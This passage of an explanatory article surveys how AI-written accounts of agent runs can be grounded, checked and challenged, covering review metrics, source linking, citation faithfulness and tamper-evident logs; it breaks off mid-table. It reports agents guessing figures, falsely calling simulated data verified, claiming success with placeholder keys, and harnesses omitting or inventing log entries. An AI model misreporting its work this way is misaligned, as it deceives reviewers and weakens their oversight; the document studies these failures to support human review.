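# Interface designs for grounded and contestable AI explanations of agent activity

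## What are these interfaces for, and how can we tell whether one works?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, opening pages, running code and editing files, and chooses each step based on the results so far. Software around the model logs these steps in the agent's record. The record contains the messages between user and agent, the tool calls (the agent's requests to other software), their results, screenshots, and the changes the agent made to files, shopping carts or anything else in its environment.

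The record of a sizable job is longer than anyone wants to read, so people instead read an account, which is an AI-written description of what the agent did. An account may be a summary, a report, or an answer to a question about the run. The explainer is the AI that writes the account, and it may or may not be the agent that did the work. The reviewer is the person who reads the account and decides whether the work is acceptable.

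An account of an agent's work saves the reviewer time, but it also puts a second AI output between the reviewer and the work. The account can omit a fault or present it as a finding. A fault here is anything in the agent's work that the reviewer would reject if they saw it. Interface designers have tried to address this problem by making accounts easier to check and challenge.

Take a small task. A parent asks an agent how much the family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, for two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old who will go four times in a year. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, set this task in their studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser, and in six of twelve completed attempts the agent failed to find the youth price and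 estimated one. If the two-year-old gets in free, the sum is

saving = 4 × (2a + c) − p

where a is the adult day price, c the five-year-old's day price and p the cost of the passes. A guess for c that is $5 too high makes the saving look $20 bigger than it is. The record of such a run shows an empty search followed by an estimate going into the sum. The account may give only the total.

A claim in an account is grounded when it points to the part of the record that supports it. When the parent clicks on the child's price, the link should open the aquarium's price page. A link to the agent's own estimate is a sign that the price isn't grounded. An account is contestable when the reviewer can question, dispute or correct it and get a response. For example, the parent could ask where the price came from, supply the right one, and receive a new total. An account can have one property without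 the other. A report full of links may offer no way to object, and a chatbot may answer every objection without showing any evidence.

The main designs, applied to the aquarium:

- With linked claims, every figure in the account opens the page or step it came from.
- An overview with drill-down gives the parent a short outline of the run, any line of which opens onto the detail in the record.
- Parallel accounts come from separate assistants that each describe the same run, so that one may mention the guess where the other left it out.
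- In a debate, one AI argues that the saving is right, another argues that it is wrong, and the parent judges; researchers usually compare this with consultancy, where a single AI argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it.
- A critic is an AI with the sole job of finding faults, which here would mean reporting that the child's price has no source.
- Tools for disputing or rerunning a step let the parent mark the price as wrong and have the agent redo the sum from there.

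All of these sound sensible, but that is weak evidence that they help. Whether they do matters because people are already the main check on deployed agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An agent's accuracy without help therefore doesn't show how much human attention it will need.

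### What to measure

The fault detection rate is the share of faulty runs that reviewers reject, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound runs they reject. Measuring a reviewer's performance requires both rates, because a reviewer can catch every fault by rejecting every run.

Many studies report overall accuracy instead, the share of all runs that the reviewer judged correctly. This number misleads whenever most runs are sound. Suppose an agent does 100 runs and 20 of them are faulty:

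| What the reviewer does | Faults caught (of 20) | Sound runs rejected (of 80) | Fault detection rate | False rejection rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Rejects only glaring cases | 4 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 84% |
| Checks closely | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10% | 84% |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

If 20 of 100 cases are faulty, a reviewer who accepts everything is 80% accurate but catches no faults. A reviewer who checks closely, catching 12 faults and wrongly rejecting 8 sound cases, is 84% accurate. So is a reviewer who catches only four glaring faults, misses the other 16, and rejects no sound cases. Their scores are equal because accuracy treats a missed fault and a needless rejection as equally bad. If a missed fault does more harm, the close checker is better despite having the same accuracy.

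Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, helps somewhat. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is what a reviewer would get by rejecting the same number of runs at random. The reviewer who accepts everything scores 0, the one who rejects only glaring cases scores about 0.29, and the close checker scores 0.50. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports a real case of the problem, comparing an automatic detector with a human reviewer on whether agents had genuinely verified their work. The reviewer answered "no" for 75 of 81 runs, so a detector that always answered "no" would have matched 93% of the labels. The actual detector's kappa was 0.29, only fair agreement by the paper's standard.

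Time and confidence are the other usual measures, but neither can replace fault detection. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote Python programs with a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. Each person received some correct code, some code that visibly failed its checks, and some with a silent defect that passed the checks but broke a requirement. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 they missed.

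That is a failure of calibration, the match between how confident reviewers are and how often they are right. When well-calibrated reviewers are 90% sure, they are right about nine times in ten. In the first half of the experiment, average confidence was 4.30 for defects that people caught and 4.12 for defects that they missed, so a manager could hardly have used the ratings to tell which programs were broken. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked distinguished the two a little better, averaging 4.14 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones.

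Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the code, but it is still a reason to be suspicious of an interface whose only result is faster review, because people may have needed the time it saves to find defects.

### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. In a test where reviewers accept or reject whole runs, the overreliance rate is 100% minus the fault detection rate. The opposite, underreliance, appears as false rejection of correct runs.

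Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, which is something people do, from trust, which is something they feel. A parent may distrust the agent but still accept its total because they are busy cooking dinner. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't measure overreliance, so older research developed several behavioural measures. The simplest is agreement, which is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. But people may also agree with an AI because they had already worked out the same answer. To account for this, researchers can ask for an answer first and then measure the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. For numerical answers, weight of advice measures how far people move towards the AI's answer. If the parent first guesses a saving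 of $60, reads an account that gives $100 and settles on $90, they have moved three quarters of the way, so the weight is 0.75.

None of this shows whether moving was a good idea. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call reliance appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who always follows a highly accurate AI, like the reviewer who accepts everything, will score well without exercising any judgement.

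Measurement is harder when the AI's output is text. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that older methods assume a single recommendation with a known right answer, but a language model's output may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. The aquarium account, for example, might give the right price for the pass and the wrong price for the child's ticket. They also note that a conversation has no single moment when the person takes the advice. They propose, among other things, experiments with planted errors and logs of whether people check anything.

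Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, ran a study of this sort with 77 participants. In one task, participants planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot in which the researchers had planted 20 checkable errors, such as wrong admission prices. The researchers scored overreliance as the share of those errors left in the finished itinerary. This task is much more like reviewing an agent's account than answering a yes-or-no quiz, because participants could keep some of the output and discard the rest. The researchers also logged clicks, scrolling and pasting. Heavy overreliers typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while people with low scores did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. These are correlations, and it is easy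 to read too much into such logs. For example, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who caught a silent defect spent a larger share of their time not typing.

Reviewers may also notice a fault without acting on it. In a test reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then judged an AI system's ratings of the same videos. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, but revised their own ratings only 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. A study of an interface for accounts should therefore record both the doubts reviewers voice and what they finally do with the run.

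### What a fair test needs

The experimenter has to know, independently of the account under test, where the faults are. This is less common than one might expect. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, the human reviewer could see the automatic labels while checking them, and confirmed all of a run's labels in one step for 67 of the 90 runs. The perfect agreement on whether final answers were correct comes entirely from those 67 runs, and the paper warns that the procedure favours agreement.

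The known faults should include omissions. Liu and colleagues' Copenhagen errors were false statements, which a careful person could look up, but an agent can also go wrong by leaving something undone. For example, the Seattle Aquarium has a separate price for Washington residents, which a buyer sees only after ticking a box. If an agent never ticks it, every sentence in its account can be true and every link can work, but the family still gets the wrong answer. A test made up only of false statements would overrate any design that attaches evidence to statements, because an omission leaves no statement to attach evidence to.

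The share of faulty runs also matters, and experimenters nearly always set it too high because they want to study faults. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, four of every six programs were broken. Rates from such a study don't transfer directly to everyday use. If the experts' rates from *EduPanel*, 44% detection and 10% false alarms, held for 100 runs of which 50 were faulty, overall accuracy would be 67%, compared with 50% from accepting everything. With 20 faulty runs, it would be about 81%, compared with 80%. With 5, it would be about 88%, compared with 95%, and roughly four in five of the experts' rejections would be mistakes.

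That arithmetic holds only if people stay equally alert when faults are rare, and they may not. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and a cruder comparison of defects before and after any visible failure found no difference (39% against 40%). But if one good result is enough to make people less alert, a reviewer whose agent has worked well for a month is probably much less alert than a volunteer who has just watched it fail.

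A new interface also needs to be compared with the raw log and with redoing the task. A design that can't beat the raw log has added nothing. And if the parent can look up the aquarium's prices in two minutes, an account that takes five minutes to check is useless, however well they check it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants use a browser freely in their controlled study, and think this may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces, because many people just did the task themselves. It also helps to separate the effect of the account from the effect of the bare answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a way to do this by revealing the AI's prediction and its explanation in stages and seeing what the explanation changes.

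Finally, the explainer must sometimes be wrong. If every account in the experiment is truthful, participants do best by believing all of them, which is the habit an interface should break. The agent's run and the explainer's account of it can fail separately. The agent may guess the child's price, and the explainer may either report the guess accurately or say the price came from the aquarium's website. The explainer can also wrongly flag a correct price. A fair test includes both sound and faulty runs, each with both accurate and inaccurate accounts, and reports the results for each combination separately.

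### What earlier research leads one to expect

Many studies have examined how people make decisions with AI help, and most of them should lower expectations. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was small, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores) of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

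In these experiments, people with AI help did clearly better than people without it (g = 0.64), but they mostly failed to improve on the better partner working alone. People often misquote this result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for instance, report it as human-AI teams doing worse than either partner alone. Where the AI was the better partner, letting it decide alone would have produced better results. For an agent's reviewer, that corresponds to accepting everything.

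Many of the experiments showed people the AI's reasons or its confidence along with its answer, and neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This is the finding most relevant to AI-written accounts. Results did depend on the kind of task. Decisions between fixed options, which include accepting or rejecting a run, showed a loss (g = −0.27), while creative tasks showed a possible gain that was too uncertain to rely on. Relative skill mattered even more. The combination beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI scored 73% both on spotting fake hotel reviews and on identifying birds. People scored 55% on the reviews, and the two together scored 69%.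 On the birds, people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. This is probably because people who know a subject also know when to overrule the AI.

That is awkward for reviewing agents' work, because people tend to delegate tasks they can't do well or quickly themselves. But the averages cover very different experiments, from doctors reading scans to crowdworkers sorting pictures, and the literature search ended before today's agents existed. Even if explanations have no effect on average, a particular design may still work. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly, nearly all of them with novices. The intervention helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six.

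Two years later, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) responded to the pessimistic reading by checking which of the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments told participants the right answer after each case. Only ten did. Where people got explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, at 0.3, but it rested on 24 effect sizes and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten papers could explain the difference. The paper proposes that readers learn how much an explanation is worth by repeatedly finding out whether what it explained was true, which is at least plausible.

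Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment partly fits this. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had actually performed, and their success with silent defects then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. The experiment had no group without feedback, so practice alone might explain the rise. Participants' confidence also became no better calibrated. Even this much feedback is rare outside the laboratory. For example, the parent who accepts a saving overstated by $20 will probably buy the passes and never discover the error.

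## How is a claim tied to the raw record, and where can the tie break?

The parent in the aquarium example could find the $20 error by clicking on the child's price, if the click led to the source of that price in the record. Software that builds such links has to put the agent's log into a standard format, split the account into separate claims, match each claim to passages or steps, check that these support the claim, and display them as the agent saw them.

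### From log to highlighted page

Logs need a standard format because different agent software stores them in incompatible ways. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, built a system for checking what a web agent did after it has finished. One of the programs whose logs they looked at stores a run as a tree of nested operations with start and end times, and another stores it as a flat list of messages. HANSEL converts both into a sequence of steps

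T = ⟨s₁, …, sₙ⟩, where sᵢ = (oᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ, uᵢ)

Here o is the observation (the page's state and any result of the previous action), r is the agent's reasoning, a is its action, such as a click or a search, and u is the address of the page where it acted. In one step of the aquarium run, o might be the text of the ticket page and r the remark "no youth price here, I'll estimate". Keeping the two apart matters because the ticket page is evidence about the price, while the remark is only evidence about the agent.

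HANSEL then groups consecutive steps at the same address into a page, and counts a later return to that address as a new page. To find out how much of a run a reviewer needs, two researchers spent about 20 hours labelling 96 runs from two public collections of web tasks. They marked a step as evidence if someone would need it to trace or verify the answer, so search terms and filters counted as well as facts. Only 297 of the 1,177 steps (25%) and 211 of the 497 pages (42%) qualified. The rest was mostly loading, scrolling, failed attempts and dead ends.

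HANSEL gives a language model the user's request, the agent's final answer and the grouped steps, and has it identify the pages the answer relied on and the snippets of those pages that matter. It doesn't split the account into claims. That is enough for an answer consisting of one price or address, but a longer account needs smaller units. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) links AI-written summaries of medical notes to the notes themselves with a chain of three prompts, which have the model summarise the note, split the summary into the smallest claims it can, and match each claim to passages in the note. Splitting helps because if the sentence "four visits would cost more than the pass, and the toddler gets in free" had a single link, the parent couldn't tell which half the linked page was meant to support.

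HANSEL picked 227 pages from the 96 runs. Its precision, the share of picked pages that the researchers had also marked, was 80.2%, and its recall, the share of marked pages that it picked, was 86.3%. That is about 182 correct picks, 45 unnecessary ones and 29 misses. For Traceable Text, physicians reviewed 159 links across 10 notes and found 129 completely correct (81%), 18 with slight differences in meaning and 12 wrong. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because HANSEL's measure whether a page was relevant to the answer, while Traceable Text's measure whether a passage matched a particular claim.

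Checking whether the record supports a claim is the slow part. The physicians took 10 to 25 minutes to validate and correct each summary-note pair, although a typical summary had 150 words and a typical note 300. People are unlikely to do this for everyday agent runs, so a deployed system has to rely on automatic checks, such as classifiers that predict whether one text implies another, or leave the checking to the reviewer.

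The tie can also break when the interface displays the source. A bare web address is often useless because it opens the page in its default state, without the filters and search terms the agent had applied. HANSEL replays the agent's clicks, scrolling and filters in a browser inside its own window and highlights the relevant snippets in red. In its small user study, people verified answers faster with it than with ordinary source links. But the replayed page is live, so it may have changed since the run. If the aquarium raises its prices overnight, the parent will see the new price and may blame the agent for an error it didn't make. A saved copy avoids this, but the parent can't click around in it. Text logs are easier to link to. *AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues) describes a tool that gives every line of a log a permanent number when it imports the log. A button next to each finding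 opens the exact lines behind it.

### Building the references into the text

Traceable Text adds its links after the model has written the summary, and Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that such links don't necessarily show how the model produced the summary. SymGen, the method in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), creates the links as the model writes. It works with structured data, such as a table of basketball statistics. SymGen prompts the model to write the name of a data field instead of the value in it, and a program then fills in the value. For example, the model writes visitor.city, and the reader sees "Portland".

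In the SymGen paper, three authors judged the references in 20 basketball reports and found 99.8% correct with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4. A simple alternative, which searches the finished text for every value in the table, got 35% and 46%. Searching fails because the same number can appear in many fields, so a "30" might be a player's points or a team's rebounds. The comparison somewhat overstates SymGen's advantage, since a language model that matches claims to passages, as in Traceable Text, should do much better than a text search.

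For the aquarium, SymGen would draft the saving as something like 4 × (2 × adult_price + child_price) − pass_price. If the data contained no child_price, the program would print "undefined", which is far more useful to the parent than a plausible number. But if the agent had saved its guess as child_price, the reference would correctly point to a guessed price. In some of the tests, up to 4% of outputs contained a reference that the program couldn't fill in, and the model can still write sentences without references. Much of an agent's record is also free text and screenshots, which have no fields to refer to.

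### The passage does not support the claim

A link fails most obviously when the linked passage doesn't fully support the claim, and the mismatch is often small. One physician objected to a link from "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", which often but not always causes both. In other cases, a claim linked to only one of two relevant sentences. A reviewer who only glances at such a passage will miss the mismatch because the topic is right.

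A link to a passage that contradicts the claim may do less harm. Most of Traceable Text's wrong links came from invented content in the summary. In one of the paper's examples, the summary says that the doctor requested more tests to monitor blood pressure, while the linked passage says that the patient's hypertension is stable and that the current treatment should continue. The link doesn't support the summary, but it leads the reader to the sentence that refutes it. Readers in the user study answered questions about invented content better with links than without. A linking tool that hid every claim without good support would therefore also hide some useful evidence.

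### The passage supports the claim but did not produce it

A model may know from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write that down, and then look for a document to cite. The citation is correct even though the model never used the document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. On their definition, a citation is faithful only if it meets three conditions:

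- the document is among those the model retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document causally affected the statement.

Most tests of citations check only whether the source supports the claim, not whether the model used it. A reviewer can't tell a faithful citation from a post-rationalised one by reading the source more carefully, because the two can be identical on the page. Wallat and colleagues consider links added in a separate step after writing to be unfaithful by design, because they don't show how the model arrived at the text. Links that the model writes along with the text may be faithful but aren't guaranteed to be, and in the paper's experiment up to 57% were not. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control to an existing test and found a lower rate of unfaithful citations, about one in seven on questions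 based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained by reinforcement learning to get answers right. This training didn't make citations more faithful, and one of the three agents did slightly worse than the model it started from.

This may not matter much to a reviewer checking a claim about the world. If the aquarium's page gives the same child's price as the account, the price is right, wherever the agent got it. But an account of an agent's work also contains claims about what the agent did. "I took the price from the aquarium's website" is false if the agent guessed correctly, and a parent who believes it will trust the next guess too. A reviewer can catch some of these false claims by checking the order of steps in the record. If the agent first used the price at step 9 and didn't open the page until step 14, the page can't be the source. Even if the agent opened the page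 first, that wouldn't prove the price came from it.

Sometimes the final answer doesn't come from anything the agents did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a text scan of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an "orchestrator" that plans and delegates. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. A tool that links answers to sources could probably find a web page matching some of these answers, but those links would be misleading.

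### The passage is the agent's own narration

An agent's record mixes what the environment returned with what the agent wrote about it. A link to the agent's remark "I have confirmed the youth price" shows only that the agent made the remark. Of the 532 snippets HANSEL highlighted, 446 (84%) were valid, and some of the rest were invalid because the model had treated its own reasoning as page content.

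AI explainers are bad at telling who wrote the passages they quote. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three AI models read records from five coding agents and quote the passages their answers rested on. A mechanical rule then identified the source of each passage: the agent, the harness (the software that runs the agent's tools and writes the log) recording a tool's output, or someone outside the harness. For the three models, 69%, 41% and 48% of the quotations came from something other than the agent's own words. By the models' own labels, these shares were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher. Between 4% and 15% of the quotations weren't in the material the models read.

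An interface therefore shouldn't rely on the explainer to label the quality of its own links. A format like HANSEL's already stores observations and reasoning separately, so a simple rule could show links to reasoning in a different colour. That would have helped with a run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* in which a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. It wouldn't help with every fabrication. In other runs, agents passed a placeholder such as YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY to a tool, which then returned a success message. The rule would treat that message as an observation because it is real output from the environment, even though it is worthless as evidence.

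### The account leaves something out

All the failures so far leave the reviewer with a link to inspect. When the account omits something, there is no claim and so no link. Even if every claim is present, the pipeline may miss some of the evidence. Suppose that the aquarium answer depends on three pages, for the adult price, the child's price and the pass, and that HANSEL finds each with a probability of 86.3%. If misses are independent, the chance that all three appear is

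0.863 × 0.863 × 0.863 ≈ 0.64

so more than a third of such answers would come with something missing. Misses may well cluster in the same difficult runs, which would make complete sets more common. But however the misses depend on each other, the chance of a complete set can't exceed 86% or fall below 59% (1 − 3 × 0.137). The researchers found an average of 2.2 evidence pages per run, so three is not an unusual number.

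HANSEL also omits some pages by design. Its prompt instructs the model to discard abandoned plans and report the path that led to the agent's answer. This keeps the display short, but it favors evidence that supports the answer and may leave out a page that refutes it, such as one the agent misread and left.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that such evidence is common. It examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, and in 68 of them (72%) the record contained something that contradicted the error before the failure showed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. An account that follows the agents' own reasoning will leave out whatever the agents ignored.

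These numbers need some caution because a language model did the labelling, and the paper reports no check of its agreement with human annotators. All the runs had failed, so the study doesn't show how often sound runs also contain apparent contradicting evidence. If they often do, a tool that searched for it would raise many false alarms. Still, searching the record for passages that conflict with each claim seems at least as worthwhile as searching for passages that support it.

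A few existing features make omissions visible. When an agent answers from memory, HANSEL has no evidence pages to show, and the empty screen serves as a warning. In one of the 96 runs, an agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar near a Philadelphia museum after noting that it was "answering using domain knowledge". In Traceable Text, a reader can hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covers, which leaves the omitted text unhighlighted. This works for a 300-word note, but in an agent's log, where three steps in four aren't evidence for anything, nearly everything would remain unhighlighted.

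### Tracing a figure back through the run

A claim usually links to one place in the record, but the fault may have occurred much earlier. In the failed runs just described, the first fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared a median of two thirds of the run later. If the parent clicks on the total saving and sees the step that added up the figures, the sum will look correct even if an earlier step supplied a wrong figure.

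A provenance graph shows where each input came from. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an ordinary chronological log by treating every tool call as an action and every input or output as a piece of data. It draws an edge from a piece of data to a later action if the action's arguments refer to that data, for instance by filename, address or identifier. The parent could then trace the total back to the sum, then to the adult price and the ticket page, but would find no source page for the child's price.

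A shared value is weaker evidence of a connection than a shared filename. If the agent guesses $20 and an earlier page happens to mention $20 parking, a program that matches values will suggest a connection that doesn't exist. AgentTrails therefore stores such matches as candidates, has a language model refine the graph, and keeps exact edges, candidates and the model's edits distinguishable. The accuracy of these graphs is still unknown. Wu, Castelo and colleagues have labelled 234 correct edges by hand in 10 logs, but haven't finished the evaluation. AgentGraph also produces a graph, using a language model for most of the extraction. The paper argues that linking each element to numbered lines reduces the risk of invented elements, but it gives no error rate. A reviewer can use the links to check elements in the graph, but not to find edges the model missed.

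### When the record itself is incomplete

Everything up to this point assumes that the record is true. Developers increasingly offer tamper-evident logs as a guarantee of that. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a typical one, a small Python package that writes one line for each action an agent takes. Each line includes a hash of the line before, which is a short fingerprint computed from its content:

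hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where eᵢ is the new entry and H the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone changes entry 5 afterwards, its fingerprint changes, so entry 6 no longer matches, and anyone can detect this by recomputing the chain. The idea is decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies it to agent runs, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the check on one such log, with ten entries, detected all 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries. But the attacker in that test lacked the secret key used to compute the fingerprints, and none of the attempts cut off the end of the log. Whoever runs the agent often controls the whole log and can rebuild the chain without an embarrassing entry. An outside party can prevent this by regularly storing the number of entries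 and the latest fingerprint.

Even that protects only what reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that sealing a log can't make up for missing entries. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both, including its signatures, fingerprints and any copies held elsewhere. A rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict on both histories, so any definite verdict will be wrong about one of them. In an invented teaching example from Zhao and colleagues, a signed log of three emails passes every check, but the mail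 server shows that the agent's account sent four.

A hash chain can verify a record that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, then made the harness omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs. They also ran SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, unmodified. When the model sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the message and logged neither the message nor the rejection. It rejected messages for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs. Of the 365 unaltered records they checked, 33 were misleading, and nothing in a record showed whether it was one of them.

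The remedy is a second log that the agent's harness doesn't write. Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between harness and model, along with the processes the harness started and the files it changed, and compared this log with the harness's own record. They treated anything missing from the harness's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention. On runs with a model that played no part in developing the rules, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It can miss a falsehood that the harness both shows the model and writes in its record, because the traffic then contains the falsehood too. In a trial of this case, the second log revealed the falsehood only because it also stored whether the tests in question had passed.

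Other designs have different parties keep the second log, with similar limits. In *HANSARD* (2026), outside observers number the events on each channel they watch, so a missing event on one of those channels leaves a gap in the numbers. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the services that an agent contacts write receipts. If there are no receipts, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have acted somewhere that doesn't issue them.

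A complete record is especially important for showing that an agent failed to do something. A log with no click on the box for Washington residents proves that the aquarium agent didn't tick the box, but only if the log is complete. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept an absence as proof of a violation only when the relevant record is complete.

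## Do links to sources make people check, and does checking catch errors?

Suppose the child's price in the aquarium account links to the correct entry in the record, but that entry is the agent's own estimate. The parent will learn that the price is a guess only by opening the link and recognising the entry as an estimate.

A link to a source can affect a reader in three ways. It can make the price look trustworthy, so the parent believes it without opening the link. It can prompt a check the parent wouldn't otherwise have thought of. It can also save effort for a parent who is already checking, because one click is quicker than searching a long log. The first effect makes people more likely to accept the price whether it is right or wrong, so a link that nobody opens may do more harm than good.

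Researchers have studied these two effects mostly with chatbot answers and summaries rather than agents' records, and they seldom measure them separately. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes skepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies it reviews measured reliance, and few measured the other two directly. When people accepted fewer wrong answers, the studies therefore often don't show why.

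### Links help when readers know what to look for

The best result for links comes from the user study of Traceable Text, where hovering over a phrase in a summary highlights the matching passage in the medical note beside it. Kambhamettu and colleagues analysed the answers of 20 people, most of them from a patient and family advisory council. Each person answered eight questions about eight different notes, half with links and half without. Four of the summaries contained a real hallucination by GPT-4. Physicians had verified the other four summaries and their links, and participants knew this.

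With the faulty summaries, people answered 5 of 40 questions correctly (12.5%) without links and 28 of 40 (70%) with them. They were also faster with links, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. With the verified summaries, the share of correct answers rose from 75% to 90% with links. This wasn't statistically significant (p = .08), but a study with 40 answers per condition could easily miss a real gain of that size. Confidence didn't differ significantly between the two interfaces, even on the faulty summaries, where people without links were usually wrong.

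The task favoured the links, because Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote the questions so that readers had to notice and resolve a disagreement between summary and note. Readers could tell from each question which part of the summary mattered, and the link from there often led to the passage that contradicted it. Without such a question, a reader has to decide which links to open. The notes were also short, and every summary in that part of the study contained an error. By comparison, when medical residents reviewed 34 of GPT-4's summaries, they found fabrications in three and unsupported extrapolations in three.

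The study is good evidence that links help people resolve a doubt about a particular claim, but it provides little evidence about whether they will doubt a claim in the first place. In the last part of the study, participants read their own medical notes without any questions to answer. Six read the summary first and used the links to look up details, and three of those six followed every link.

### How often people open links

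In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations from a web search for the answer's content, while others got random ones from other people's questions. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least one.

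People checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. The study counted a check whenever someone hovered the mouse over a citation, which revealed a web address, even if they didn't read the source. If everyone had been equally likely to check any given answer, about 64% of people would have checked at least once in ten answers. The actual share was lower because a minority did most of the checking.

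In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates used nine chat platforms and judged the accuracy of each answer, which is much closer to a reviewer's job. Hover and click rates were still below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The sample is very small, but people told to judge accuracy should, if anything, check more than usual.

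People's own reports suggest more checking than the logs do. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 94.7% reported verifying answers at least some of the time. This is consistent with the logs, because someone who checks one answer in ten does check some of the time. But an employer would learn very little from staff saying that they check the agent's work. One of the study's interviewees said that she clicks on sources but probably wouldn't in a rush, because of the extra work.

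### What sources and explanations do to right and wrong answers

A preregistered experiment with 308 people measured acceptance as well as clicking. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave each participant eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, together with the answer of a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, and participants didn't know this. Its answers came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without links to three real web pages. Participants could open the links but had instructions not to search the web themselves. They gave the same answer as Theta at these rates:

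| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong (overreliance) |
|---|---|---|
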